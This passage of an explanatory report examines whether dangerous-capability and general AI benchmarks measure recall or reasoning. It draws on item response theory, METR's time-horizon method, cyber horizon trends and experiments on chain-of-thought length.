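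If every model can answer a hazardous question, that matters to someone deciding on safeguards, even though the question no longer helps to rank the models. Saturation does change what differences between scores mean. If a test had 60 questions on common facts, 20 puzzles and 20 questions on obscure facts, early models would differ mainly in how many common facts they knew. Later models would get all 60 of those questions right and differ only on the rest. A five-point gain, which would once have come mainly from knowing more common facts, could then come from solving more puzzles, knowing more obscure facts, or both.

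### Wrong answer keys and refusals

A mistake in the answer key can make an easy question look very hard. Suppose the key for the apple question in an earlier section said that mould turns the flesh brown. Models that know about enzymes would always lose the mark, while weak models would sometimes gain it by guessing.

Land and Bikel use this reversal to find faulty keys. They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions from seven general benchmarks. To the IRT formula they added a fourth quantity, d, which is the highest chance any model can have of matching the key. For each question, they fit the formula once with d set to 1, so that stronger models match the key more often, and once with d set to 0, so that stronger models match it less often. A hard question with a correct key usually fits the first version better, because the strongest models begin to get it right, while a question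 with a wrong key fits the second.

Among the 200 questions that the method flagged most strongly for a faulty key, 95% did have one, excluding questions with no clear best answer. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 questions before fitting because every text-generating model had given the same answer. Most of those answers were correct, but where the shared answer differs from the key, the key is suspect.

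Land and Bikel's method of checking their results is weak for specialised biology. They had GPT-5.4 combine the opinions of several strong models on whether each key was right. If strong models share a misconception, they will all miss the question and then judge the key to be wrong. Land and Bikel did not attempt these judgements for GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, because they are hard to assess without expert knowledge. VCT would pose the same problem, since it includes a few questions on which models consistently disagree with the experts' key.

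Wrong answer keys can also mislead an evaluator who is trying to explain why some questions are harder. The writer of a long question has more chances to make a mistake. If long questions have more wrong keys, the weight for the number of steps will be too high, and the test will appear to demand more reasoning than it does.

Refusals can have the opposite effect. Suppose a question has a discrimination of 1 and can't be guessed, and a model of average ability has an 80% chance of knowing the answer. The question's difficulty is then −ln(0.8/0.2), or about −1.4. If such models refuse half the time and the evaluator counts refusals as wrong, their success rate falls to 40% and the estimated difficulty rises to about 0.4. That increase of 1.8 is more than twice the effect of two extra steps in test A. Models are likely to refuse the most hazardous questions most often. If those questions also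 concern the rarest facts, the evaluator will attribute the extra difficulty to rarity and overestimate how much the test depends on recall.

Models also differ in how readily they refuse, and this has little to do with their accuracy. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three traits explained 77% of the variation between models on their safety benchmarks. One was refusal strictness, which was almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01). Models that were strict about harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones. These benchmarks measure how a model behaves rather than what it could help someone do, but a strict model would probably also refuse questions in a biology test.

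Evaluators can treat refused questions as missing instead of wrong, since IRT can place models on the same scale even if they answered different questions. This assumes that refusal is unrelated to whether the model would have been right. It also doesn't replace the data lost to refusals. SecureBio had this problem with ABLE, its test of a protein-design task that uses specialised biological AI tools. After a correction for refusals, a pre-release model performed about as well as other leading models, but it had refused so often that SecureBio could not take the analysis much further.

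### WMDP and "general reasoning"

If a test measures both recall and reasoning, evaluators can use a form of IRT with several abilities. As *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) explains, each model has a score for each ability, and each question has a weight for each ability. A question about the gas that makes bread rise might put nearly all its weight on knowledge, while a logic puzzle might put most of it on reasoning. The program finds the abilities from patterns in the answers but doesn't label them, so researchers have to decide what each one represents.

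Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applies this method to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, chose six benchmarks used to measure reasoning and ten from its own set of safety tests, including WMDP. The analysis did not use these groupings. It identified two main abilities, which Ai2 named "general reasoning" and "safety", and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated it.

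Models with stronger general reasoning answered more WMDP questions correctly. The correlation between general reasoning and WMDP scores was −0.89, which is negative because Ai2 counts failing to give the dangerous answer as a success. WMDP scores had only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation with safety, which suggests that refusals had little effect on them.

The ability's name is misleading, so it is not good evidence that WMDP mostly tests reasoning. The ability correlates most strongly with MMLU-Pro (0.97), a harder version of MMLU that requires a great deal of subject knowledge. Its correlation with GPQA, which requires specialist science, is 0.81. The correlations are lower for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems (0.70), and for MuSR, which asks for multi-step reasoning about short stories (0.67). Noisier scores could explain some of the difference, but "general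 ability" would be a safer name because the ability tracks a broad exam more closely than it tracks mathematics.

A pure measure of reasoning could correlate strongly with a pure test of recall, because larger and newer models tend to have both more knowledge and better reasoning. Suppose knowledge and reasoning correlate at 0.9 across a group of models. Suppose also that WMDP questions require no reasoning, so scores depend only on knowledge and correlate with it at 0.97. If nothing else links WMDP scores to reasoning, they will still correlate with it at 0.97 × 0.9, or about 0.87, which is close to Ai2's figure.

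Li and colleagues made Zephyr-7B forget hazardous biology while keeping most of its general ability. WMDP scores would be much less closely tied to general ability in a group that included many such models. The correlation therefore depends on which models the researchers choose as well as on the questions. All the models in Ai2's analysis came out by March 2025, and Ai2 acknowledges that it could have identified different abilities with a different set of benchmarks.

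A better study would include models that know a lot but reason poorly, and others that reason well but know little, such as the small reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues tested. It would also compare WMDP scores with scores on purer tests of recall and reasoning. If WMDP scores followed model size and training data more closely than training in reasoning, they would probably reflect recall.

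Such a study would also need plenty of data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated test results under 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. They found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw the same problem in real data. They split their models in half and picked the 25 questions in one safety benchmark that discriminated best among the first half. Among the second half, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%.

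Separating several abilities is harder still, especially with few questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports attempts to fit two or three abilities to 14 smaller benchmarks. A standard check compares repeated runs of the fitting program and gives a value close to 1 if they agree. With two abilities, the value was close to 1 for only one benchmark, and it was 1.81 for GPQA Diamond. VCT and ProtocolQA are also small, so fitting knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities to either test could give a different answer on each run.

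## Do tasks that take people longer also defeat models?

Estimating difficulty from models' answers takes many models, but evaluators with only one model to test can instead estimate it by timing people. The assumption is that a problem that takes a skilled person four hours has more linked steps than one that takes ten minutes. A model that can only recall facts may manage a single step but can't work out how to connect many steps, so it should fail as tasks get longer.

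A success rate that falls as tasks get longer is weak evidence of recall, because a model that reasons also has more chances to make a mistake on a longer task. Success on long tasks is evidence of reasoning only if their solutions aren't public. If the success rate doesn't fall at all, the time people take is probably a poor measure of how hard a task is for the model.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

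METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses human times to calculate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. With base-2 logarithms, the chance P that a model completes a task is

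P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time people take, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β (beta) is the slope, or how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the one from IRT, with log₂ h as the model's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty. The main difference is that IRT estimates difficulty from the models' results, whereas METR bases it on the time people take.

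Suppose a model with a 60-minute horizon attempts a 240-minute task. The task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the difference between the logarithms is −2. With a slope of 0.6, the exponent is 1.2 and P is 1/(1 + 3.32), or about 23%. With a slope of 0.1, P is about 45%.

| Time people take | Success at slope 0.6 | Success at slope 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 55% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
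| 240 minutes | 23% | 45% |
| 960 minutes | 8% | 40% |

Both models have the same 50% horizon, but it means little for the second, which does almost as well on a 16-hour task as on a 15-minute one. At a slope of 0.6, a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 12 minutes. At a slope of 0.1, its 80% horizon would be only a quarter of a second.

If a long task were a chain of equally risky steps, a model that completes half of all 60-minute tasks would complete only 0.5⁴, or 6%, of 240-minute ones. The formula doesn't assume this. METR (2026) compared several curves in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* by how well each predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. A curve based on survival over time did about as well as METR's usual one, so the comparison doesn't show how failures build up.

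### Timing people on software tasks

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience. For most tasks, t, the time the task takes people, is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. They estimated t for 21 tasks that had no timed success.

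Models failed more often on tasks that took people longer. Across all the models, the logarithm of the time people took accounted for about four fifths of the variation in average success.

That strong relationship comes partly from comparing very different kinds of task. One three-second item is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, which a model can answer from the file names. An eight-hour item requires making a trading program run thirty times faster. Kwa and colleagues describe the tasks under a minute as measuring professional knowledge, and found a jump in success between these and longer tasks. The curve therefore partly reflects a change from recall to multi-step work.

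Among tasks of similar length, human time is a much weaker guide to whether a model will succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must separate the tasks it always completes from those it always fails.

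Models also fail long tasks for reasons that have little to do with missing facts or weak reasoning. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed attempts by OpenAI's o1 and found that it gave up too early in 16 of them. They attributed seven to faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic. GPT-4 most often failed by repeating an action that hadn't worked, as it did in 12 of 31 failed attempts.

### The comparison across subjects

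In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks from other subjects. It takes 0.6 as the typical slope, based on the original software tasks, and treats human time as too weak a predictor if most models have a slope below 0.25. With a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. For multiple-choice tests, METR added a guessing level to the formula, as IRT does.

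The human times came from very different sources, and some were rough guesses.

| Benchmark | Source of the human times | Did success fall as time rose? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's software tasks | Timed attempts, with some estimates | Yes, with a slope of about 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | A rule of thumb of 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard | Yes, more steeply |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Mean of two experts' times for each question | Yes for a weak model, hardly for the strongest |
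| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video | Only weakly |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | Length of recorded demonstrations | Not tested, because METR assumed a slope of 0.6 |

GPQA is the closest of these to a dangerous-capability test, since its questions cover biology and chemistry as well as physics. Questions that took experts longer were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo, but this pattern was much weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As models approached the top score, their success on a question was no longer related to how long it took people.

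We would expect a flat slope if the stronger models had learned enough science to recall most of the answers, but wrong answer keys could also produce one. METR suggests an IRT analysis to check whether faulty labels explain o3-mini's low slope on GPQA. A strong model that knows the answer to 99% of 15-minute questions and 96% of 60-minute ones would have a slope of 0.71. If 8% of the keys are wrong, it would match the key on only 91% and 88% of them. The slope would fall to 0.15, well below METR's cutoff, even though the model is still less likely to know the answers to longer questions. GPQA Diamond also has few questions and a narrow range of times, which makes any slope uncertain.

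The video results have a simpler explanation, because a video's length isn't the time a person needs to answer a question about it. Someone who can skip through an hour of film may find the relevant scene in a minute. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records the total length of the scenes needed for each answer. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of that length, a result consistent with no effect. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps. For example, a question about the colour of a hat needs one observation whether the scene lasts ten seconds or ten minutes.

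A job's price is also a poor measure of its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

A steep slope can also mislead. LiveCodeBench's slope would match that of METR's own tasks only if hard problems took people about 40 times as long as easy ones, which METR thinks is unlikely. The hard problems probably also need cleverer ideas, so a model that fails them may be missing an insight that a good programmer would have in minutes.

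### Horizons in 2025 and 2026

In METR's 2025 comparison, whose figures are now out of date, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and software. Their horizons on computer tasks that involve a screen and a mouse were 40 to 100 times shorter. Epoch AI cites a speculative calculation that would have given the chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, although they could do nothing but play chess.

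METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used tasks relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

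The models did much worse at work that requires judgment. In one task, they designed new tests for AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, contrasts these results with coding and mathematics, where models are easier to train because a program can check their answers.

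OpenAI's figures on its own research allow a rough comparison between the effects of task length and kind of work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight. The log-odds of success therefore fell with a slope of about 0.46 per doubling of task length, fairly close to METR's 0.6. But success was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. At a slope of 0.46, task length would have to double more than five times to produce a gap that large. The comparison is loose because OpenAI estimated the human times itself and the two kinds of work may differ in length.

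Very long horizons are hard to measure, partly because few people have been timed completing the longest tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the task set METR used before November had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which had measured human times. In May 2026, METR began warning that horizons above 16 hours measured with that set were unreliable.

Even measured times are noisy. METR calculated that only about 80% of attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure. Errors in the times also flatten the slope of success rate against task length, because some tasks labelled long are short and some labelled short are long. An evaluator could easily mistake the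 flatter slope for a sign of recall.

Claude Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on the tasks whose solutions were public. Without those tasks, its horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Although the drop suggests memorization, Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the solutions, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. The roughly five-hour drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks that involve making a program perform better, and Opus 4.6 is good at such work generally.

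### Cybersecurity

Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges that Amazon used, includes a first-solve time for each challenge, which is how long it took in a real competition before any team solved it. Using these times is cheaper than paying people to attempt every challenge, and the times come from skilled teams who were trying to win.

But a first-solve time also depends on the order in which teams tackle the challenges. Suppose a challenge takes 20 minutes of work, but every team leaves it until two hours into the competition because it looks unpleasant. Its first-solve time will be 2 hours 20 minutes, while an equally hard challenge that everyone opens at once might have one of 20 minutes. At a slope of 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon would have a predicted success rate of 32% on the first and 72% on the second, although the work is the same. A first-solve time also comes from the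 fastest of many teams, so it tends to be shorter in a larger competition and isn't comparable with METR's averages.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks models' horizons on its own narrow cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, counting from late 2024, when models that write long chains of thought appeared. Over a year, a horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done significantly better than either trend predicts, and AISI couldn't yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster progress.

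A short doubling time doesn't show why models are improving. They may have learned more known flaws and standard attacks, or become better at linking one step to the next. Results on longer exercises help a little in telling these explanations apart. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated network attacks. So models with similar scores on separate tasks can differ on longer sequences, although one comparison can't establish why.

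A cyber horizon also depends on how much text the evaluator lets the model produce. For its February estimate, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a separate study in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran the tasks it had failed with a limit of 10 million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours.

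Some of that increase probably came from having a second try. If the second attempts were independent of the first and the slope was 0.6, luck alone would raise the horizon from 3.1 to about 8.6 hours. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as GPT-5's did on METR's tasks, so luck probably added less than that. To measure the effect of the extra tokens, the researchers would need to rerun the failed tasks under the old limit too.

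### Little timed evidence on biology and chemistry

METR's comparison includes no test of hazardous biology or chemistry. The nearest substitute is GPQA, which has expert times, but its questions cover general biology, chemistry and physics, so its slope can't show how models would do on virology or toxic chemicals. METR lists ProtocolQA, the set of faulty laboratory procedures, among the benchmarks it wants to study next.

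Tests of dangerous capabilities more often compare models with people by score than by time. Experts scored 48% on AISI's chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions, and AISI reports that leading models have far surpassed them in biology. Average scores don't show whether the questions that took experts longest were also hardest for models. The biologists who attempted ABC-Bench had up to five hours per task, but a time limit doesn't measure how long a task takes.

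To calculate a slope for VCT or WMDP, researchers would need to know how long each question takes people and decide whether those people may search the web. A person with a search engine might need 20 minutes for a WMDP question that a specialist could answer in ten seconds. Neither time is wrong, but the two would be more than six doublings apart.

### What people do with the time

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to any use of human time as a measure of difficulty. His objection is strongest for tasks in which people spend most of their time looking things up. Suppose one item is to name the flour that a 1950s baking manual recommends for a certain rye loaf. A person needs 28 minutes to find the manual and two to read the recipe. Another item is to seat twelve wedding guests according to a page of conditions, which takes two minutes to read and 28 to solve. Both items take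 a person 30 minutes, but a model that has memorized the recipe can answer the first immediately.

METR reports that agents in its tests are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because the agents look up fewer things and can often write a program in one go. People also spend time reading and typing. Epoch AI notes that models can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

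A model that only recalls facts could still do worse on questions that take people longer to look up, because rare facts take longer to find and a model is less likely to have stored them. Its success rate would then fall steadily as human time rises, even on a test that needs no reasoning, and the slope might look just like the one for METR's software tasks.

How long a task takes also depends on what the person already knows. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers already familiar with the code. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the predicted success rate on a job is 82% if it is timed at ten minutes by a maintainer, but 39% if it is timed at 100 minutes by a contractor. The models' actual results fitted the contractors' times better, which makes sense because the models were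 also new to the code.

Task times based only on successful attempts leave out much of the difficulty. In Kwa and colleagues' study, 286 of the 558 timed attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If ten people try to identify an unusual fault in a bread oven, three who have seen it before might finish in 20 minutes, while the other seven give up after three hours. The recorded time would be 20 minutes, so the task would look short even though most of the people couldn't do it.

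For some benchmarks in the 2025 comparison, METR corrected for failure by calculating the expected total time if one person after another tried until somebody succeeded. In the oven example that is 440 minutes. METR didn't apply the correction to its own software tasks because many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lacking the relevant expertise or not trying hard enough. That is sensible for software, but in a test of specialist knowledge, missing expertise is what makes a question hard for people. Ignoring failures caused by it would hide the difference between a question that is quick for everyone and one that is quick only for people who already know the answer.

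The results also depend on who is in the human sample. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's sample is far too small and drawn largely from its researchers' peers. People also become less reliable as tasks get longer. According to Epoch AI, participants in METR's study completed nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of one-hour tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes defining the horizon as the task length up to which a model is more reliable than people. On that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But many of the people failed because they gave up, so this comparison overstates how well models perform relative to people.

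Evaluators could learn more by timing two groups of people, one with only the question and one that also has a sheet of the necessary facts. With the sheet, the time for the rye-bread item would fall from 30 minutes to two, while the seating plan would still take 30. If a model succeeds less often on items that take people longer even with the sheet, the reasoning makes those items hard for it. If it succeeds less often only on items where the sheet saves people more time, it is probably missing rare facts.

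## What does a model's own thinking time show?

Evaluators can also use a model's chain of thought to measure how much work the model itself does on an item. They give one model the same items three times, first requiring an immediate answer, then allowing a short chain of thought, and finally allowing a long one.

On a simple account, the extra writing should raise scores a lot on reasoning items but only a little on recall items. In the vinegar example, a model either has the name of the gas stored or doesn't, but calculating the mass takes several steps, which are easier if the model can write them down. A test whose scores barely rise would then mostly measure recall.

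Unlike a comparison between different models, this experiment keeps the training data and weights the same, so a higher score can't come from greater knowledge.

### Results in biology and cybersecurity

*LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) is the broadest comparison on biology tests, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks, ten times each, including WMDP's biology questions and the text-only part of VCT. Asking models to think step by step did not substantially improve their scores. But o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering, usually did better when they were allowed to reason more.

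On the simple account, the first result suggests recall and the second suggests reasoning, although the questions were the same. Scores on PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) and on the biology parts of MMLU and WMDP also levelled off well below 100%, which Justen takes as a sign of saturation and errors in the tests. A model near such a ceiling can't gain much from thinking, even if the questions require reasoning.

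Developers could repeat the comparison on newer models, but their safety reports often leave it out. Grok 4 Fast can answer with or without a chain of thought, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives results in both modes for refusals and honesty. For dangerous capabilities, it gives scores only with reasoning on: 85.2% on WMDP biology, 77.5% on WMDP chemistry and 54.5% on the text-only part of VCT. Reporting only the strongest setting, as Amazon did for Nova 2.0 Lite, makes sense for a decision about safeguards, but readers can't tell from it how much of the score depends on written thinking.

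*CyberSOCEval* (2025) tested models on two defensive cybersecurity tasks, malware analysis and threat intelligence. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did not outperform other models by as much as they had in coding and mathematics. *CyberSOCEval* suggests that these models may need more training on security material. But it compared different models, so differences in what they knew could have hidden a benefit from reasoning.

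### How much accuracy extra writing buys

General benchmarks fit the simple account better. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, analysed 151 results from seven benchmarks, mostly by pairing a reasoning model with a version from the same family that answers directly. For each pair they calculated

score = (gain in accuracy, in percentage points) / (text written with reasoning ÷ text written without it)

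If reasoning adds five points and the model writes five times as much, the score is 1. Scores were highest on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and also averaged above 1 on programming problems. They were low on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which Wani and colleagues class as knowledge recall.

Those low scores have more than one possible cause. Strong models already do well on GPQA Diamond without reasoning, so they have little room to improve. The label "knowledge recall" is also debatable for its difficult science questions. GPT-5.5 on its high setting gained slightly more from the extra writing on GPQA Diamond (1.15) than on Humanity's Last Exam (1.07), which Wani and colleagues class as reasoning.

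The formula also measures how efficiently reasoning improves accuracy, which matters more to a buyer than to a safety evaluator. If reasoning adds ten points but takes twenty times as much text, the score is only 0.5. Yet ten more correct answers in every hundred could matter a great deal to someone seeking hazardous help, and the extra text might cost them very little. The plain gain in accuracy is more useful for judging risk.

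### Thinking can help a model remember

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can't always immediately produce a fact it has stored, contrary to what the simple account assumes. The researchers took models whose reasoning can be switched on and off and asked them short factual questions without access to a search engine. They used the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA-Verified, almost all of which are about single facts, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which all follow simple templates.

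Reasoning improved results for all three models on both sets. It also helped the models find answers that they almost never produced without it, even in 100 attempts per question. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, but they had too few complex questions for a precise comparison.

They then replaced the chain of thought of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows how often the model was right on a single attempt.

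| What came before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

On both sets, meaningless text gave the model more than three quarters of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy. A model does a fixed amount of computing for each token, so a longer text gives it more computing before it has to answer. Repeating the meaningless phrase worked better than writing it once, so switching to reasoning mode doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of meaningless text and then got worse.

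The facts a model states while reasoning also help it answer correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it had to answer at once. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. Gekhman and colleagues then gave it the list without the statement that identified the tenth king, and it answered correctly with reasoning off. Filler of the same length did not help. Across the questions, giving the model a short list of facts from its own reasoning recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

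This is still recall, because the model had stored the king's name and only needed help retrieving it. But an evaluator who saw the score rise with a longer chain of thought would have counted the question as a test of reasoning.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage leading up to the fact and had it complete the statement or answer a question about it. To check whether the model could recall the fact on request, they asked four questions without the passage. Two of these reversed the direction, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

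Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly 25–34% of these facts without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. Among the models trained to reason at length, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts it did not seem to have stored. If the models had been working the answers out from other knowledge, we would expect a smaller gap between these two rates, though a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

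Thinking improved recall of rare facts the most. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages, compared with 11.3 points for facts from the most-visited. This makes the experiment's results hard to interpret on dangerous-capability tests, where the hardest questions often concern obscure facts. A large gain on those questions could mean that they require reasoning, or only that the facts are hard to retrieve.

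Calderon and colleagues found that models had trouble producing answers to the reversed questions but could pick them out from a list as easily as answers to the direct ones. Seeing the options can therefore partly replace thinking. WMDP might show only a small gain from thinking because its options help the model recall the answer. The same questions might show a larger gain without the options.

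### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Conversely, a question may require reasoning even if the model can answer it at once. For example, when asked "In which country was the inventor of the saxophone born?", a model could first identify the inventor as Adolphe Sax and then recall that he was born in Belgium, without writing either step. Unless it had stored the answer to the whole question, it would have combined two facts internally.

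*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) analyses such chains mathematically for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It proves how large a network must be to answer a question with several links directly, and describes networks close to that minimum size that can do it. A network that can write out each intermediate answer needs only about the capacity required for a single link. So a large model may be able to do internally what a smaller one has to write down. The proofs concern idealised networks and don't show how any commercial model answers a question.

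Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 437 days, or 14 months, for models denied a chain of thought. The recent estimate of 3.6 months in the previous section was for models that could write as they worked. Over a year, horizons would grow about 1.8-fold at the slower rate and tenfold at the faster one. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from separate studies, but it suggests that much of the recent progress on long tasks depends on models writing as they work.

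Even the slower rate is a problem for evaluators. One model may be able to answer a question only by writing out the steps, while its successor can answer it without writing them out. The gain from thinking would then shrink even though the question still requires the same steps, and the test would wrongly appear to measure recall.

Asking a model to think step by step can also mislead, because some models do so without being asked. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to questions for four reasoning models. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall scores on two sets of trivia questions by 1.1 and 1.3 points, but the four models gained nothing on MATH's competition problems. If a larger gain meant that a benchmark required more reasoning, these results would mean that trivia takes more reasoning than competition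 mathematics. Ma and Hewitt suspect that training had already taught the models to reason well about mathematics, while their reasoning about trivia still had room to improve.

### Do models write more when people take longer?

Researchers have also compared the number of reasoning tokens a model writes for each item with the time people take to answer it. If both increase on the same items, those items may be difficult for both the model and people. De Varda and colleagues (2025) started this line of work by testing DeepSeek-R1 on seven reasoning tasks. The correlation between token counts and human times averaged 0.57 across items within a task and reached 0.97 across task averages.

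Three studies extend the comparison. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), people chose which of two explanations better connected the beginning and end of a short story. In one story, a man works at a renaissance fair, and the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) used six of de Varda and colleagues' tasks, covering arithmetic, logic, relations between objects and judgements about causes. In *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), people matched Italian words with invented words that seemed similar in meaning.

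| Study | People and items | Relation between tokens and human difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arthur | 120 people, 160 items | Correlations of 0.23–0.55 for seven reasoning models and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model |
| Hu and Wang | 24–310 people and 20–144 items per task | Correlations of 0.24–0.91 within tasks and about 0.89 between task averages, for two models |
| Chen and colleagues | Two experiments, each with 60 people and 50 items | No consistent relation for two reasoning models |

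None of these studies used hazardous items. The high correlation between task averages is based on only six points, one per task, and the tasks range from short sums to written stories about causes. As with METR's software tasks, predicting which kinds of task take longer is much easier than ranking items of the same kind by how long they take.

Reading time could also inflate some of the correlations within tasks. In Arthur's experiment, item length correlated with human response times at 0.67, so he adjusted for length before comparing those times with token counts. Hu and Wang did not adjust their within-task correlations for length. After Arthur's adjustment, the best model's token counts accounted for about 30% of the remaining variation in human times. DeepSeek-R1 had a higher correlation than DeepSeek-V3 (0.33 against 0.20), but with 160 items the difference could be due to chance,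 so it is unclear whether training a model to reason makes its token counts a better guide to human effort.

Arthur also found that people were right only 47.8% of the time on the items DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, compared with 82.5% on the items it got right. He argues that a model that had memorized the answers wouldn't make such human-like mistakes. But each item has two options, so 47.8% is slightly worse than guessing. Some of those items may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would lower the scores of both people and the model.

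The match with people breaks down in the experiment on choosing between two invented words, where the models agreed with people hardly more often than chance. People seem to make such choices from the sound and spelling of word parts, and models divide words into different pieces. If a model isn't doing what people do, there is little reason to expect its thinking time to follow theirs. A correlation also can't distinguish reasoning from recall without a comparison set of single-fact questions, since people may take longer to remember an obscure fact and a model may write more before recalling it.

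### What else affects the number of tokens?

A model's training affects how much it writes. According to Hu and Wang, Vankov and colleagues found that a model wrote at length even about 2 + 2, and argued that token counts may reflect learned wordiness. Hu and Wang tested this with arithmetic problems that differed in specific ways, such as having two or three numbers to add. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, so they weren't writing the same amount every time.

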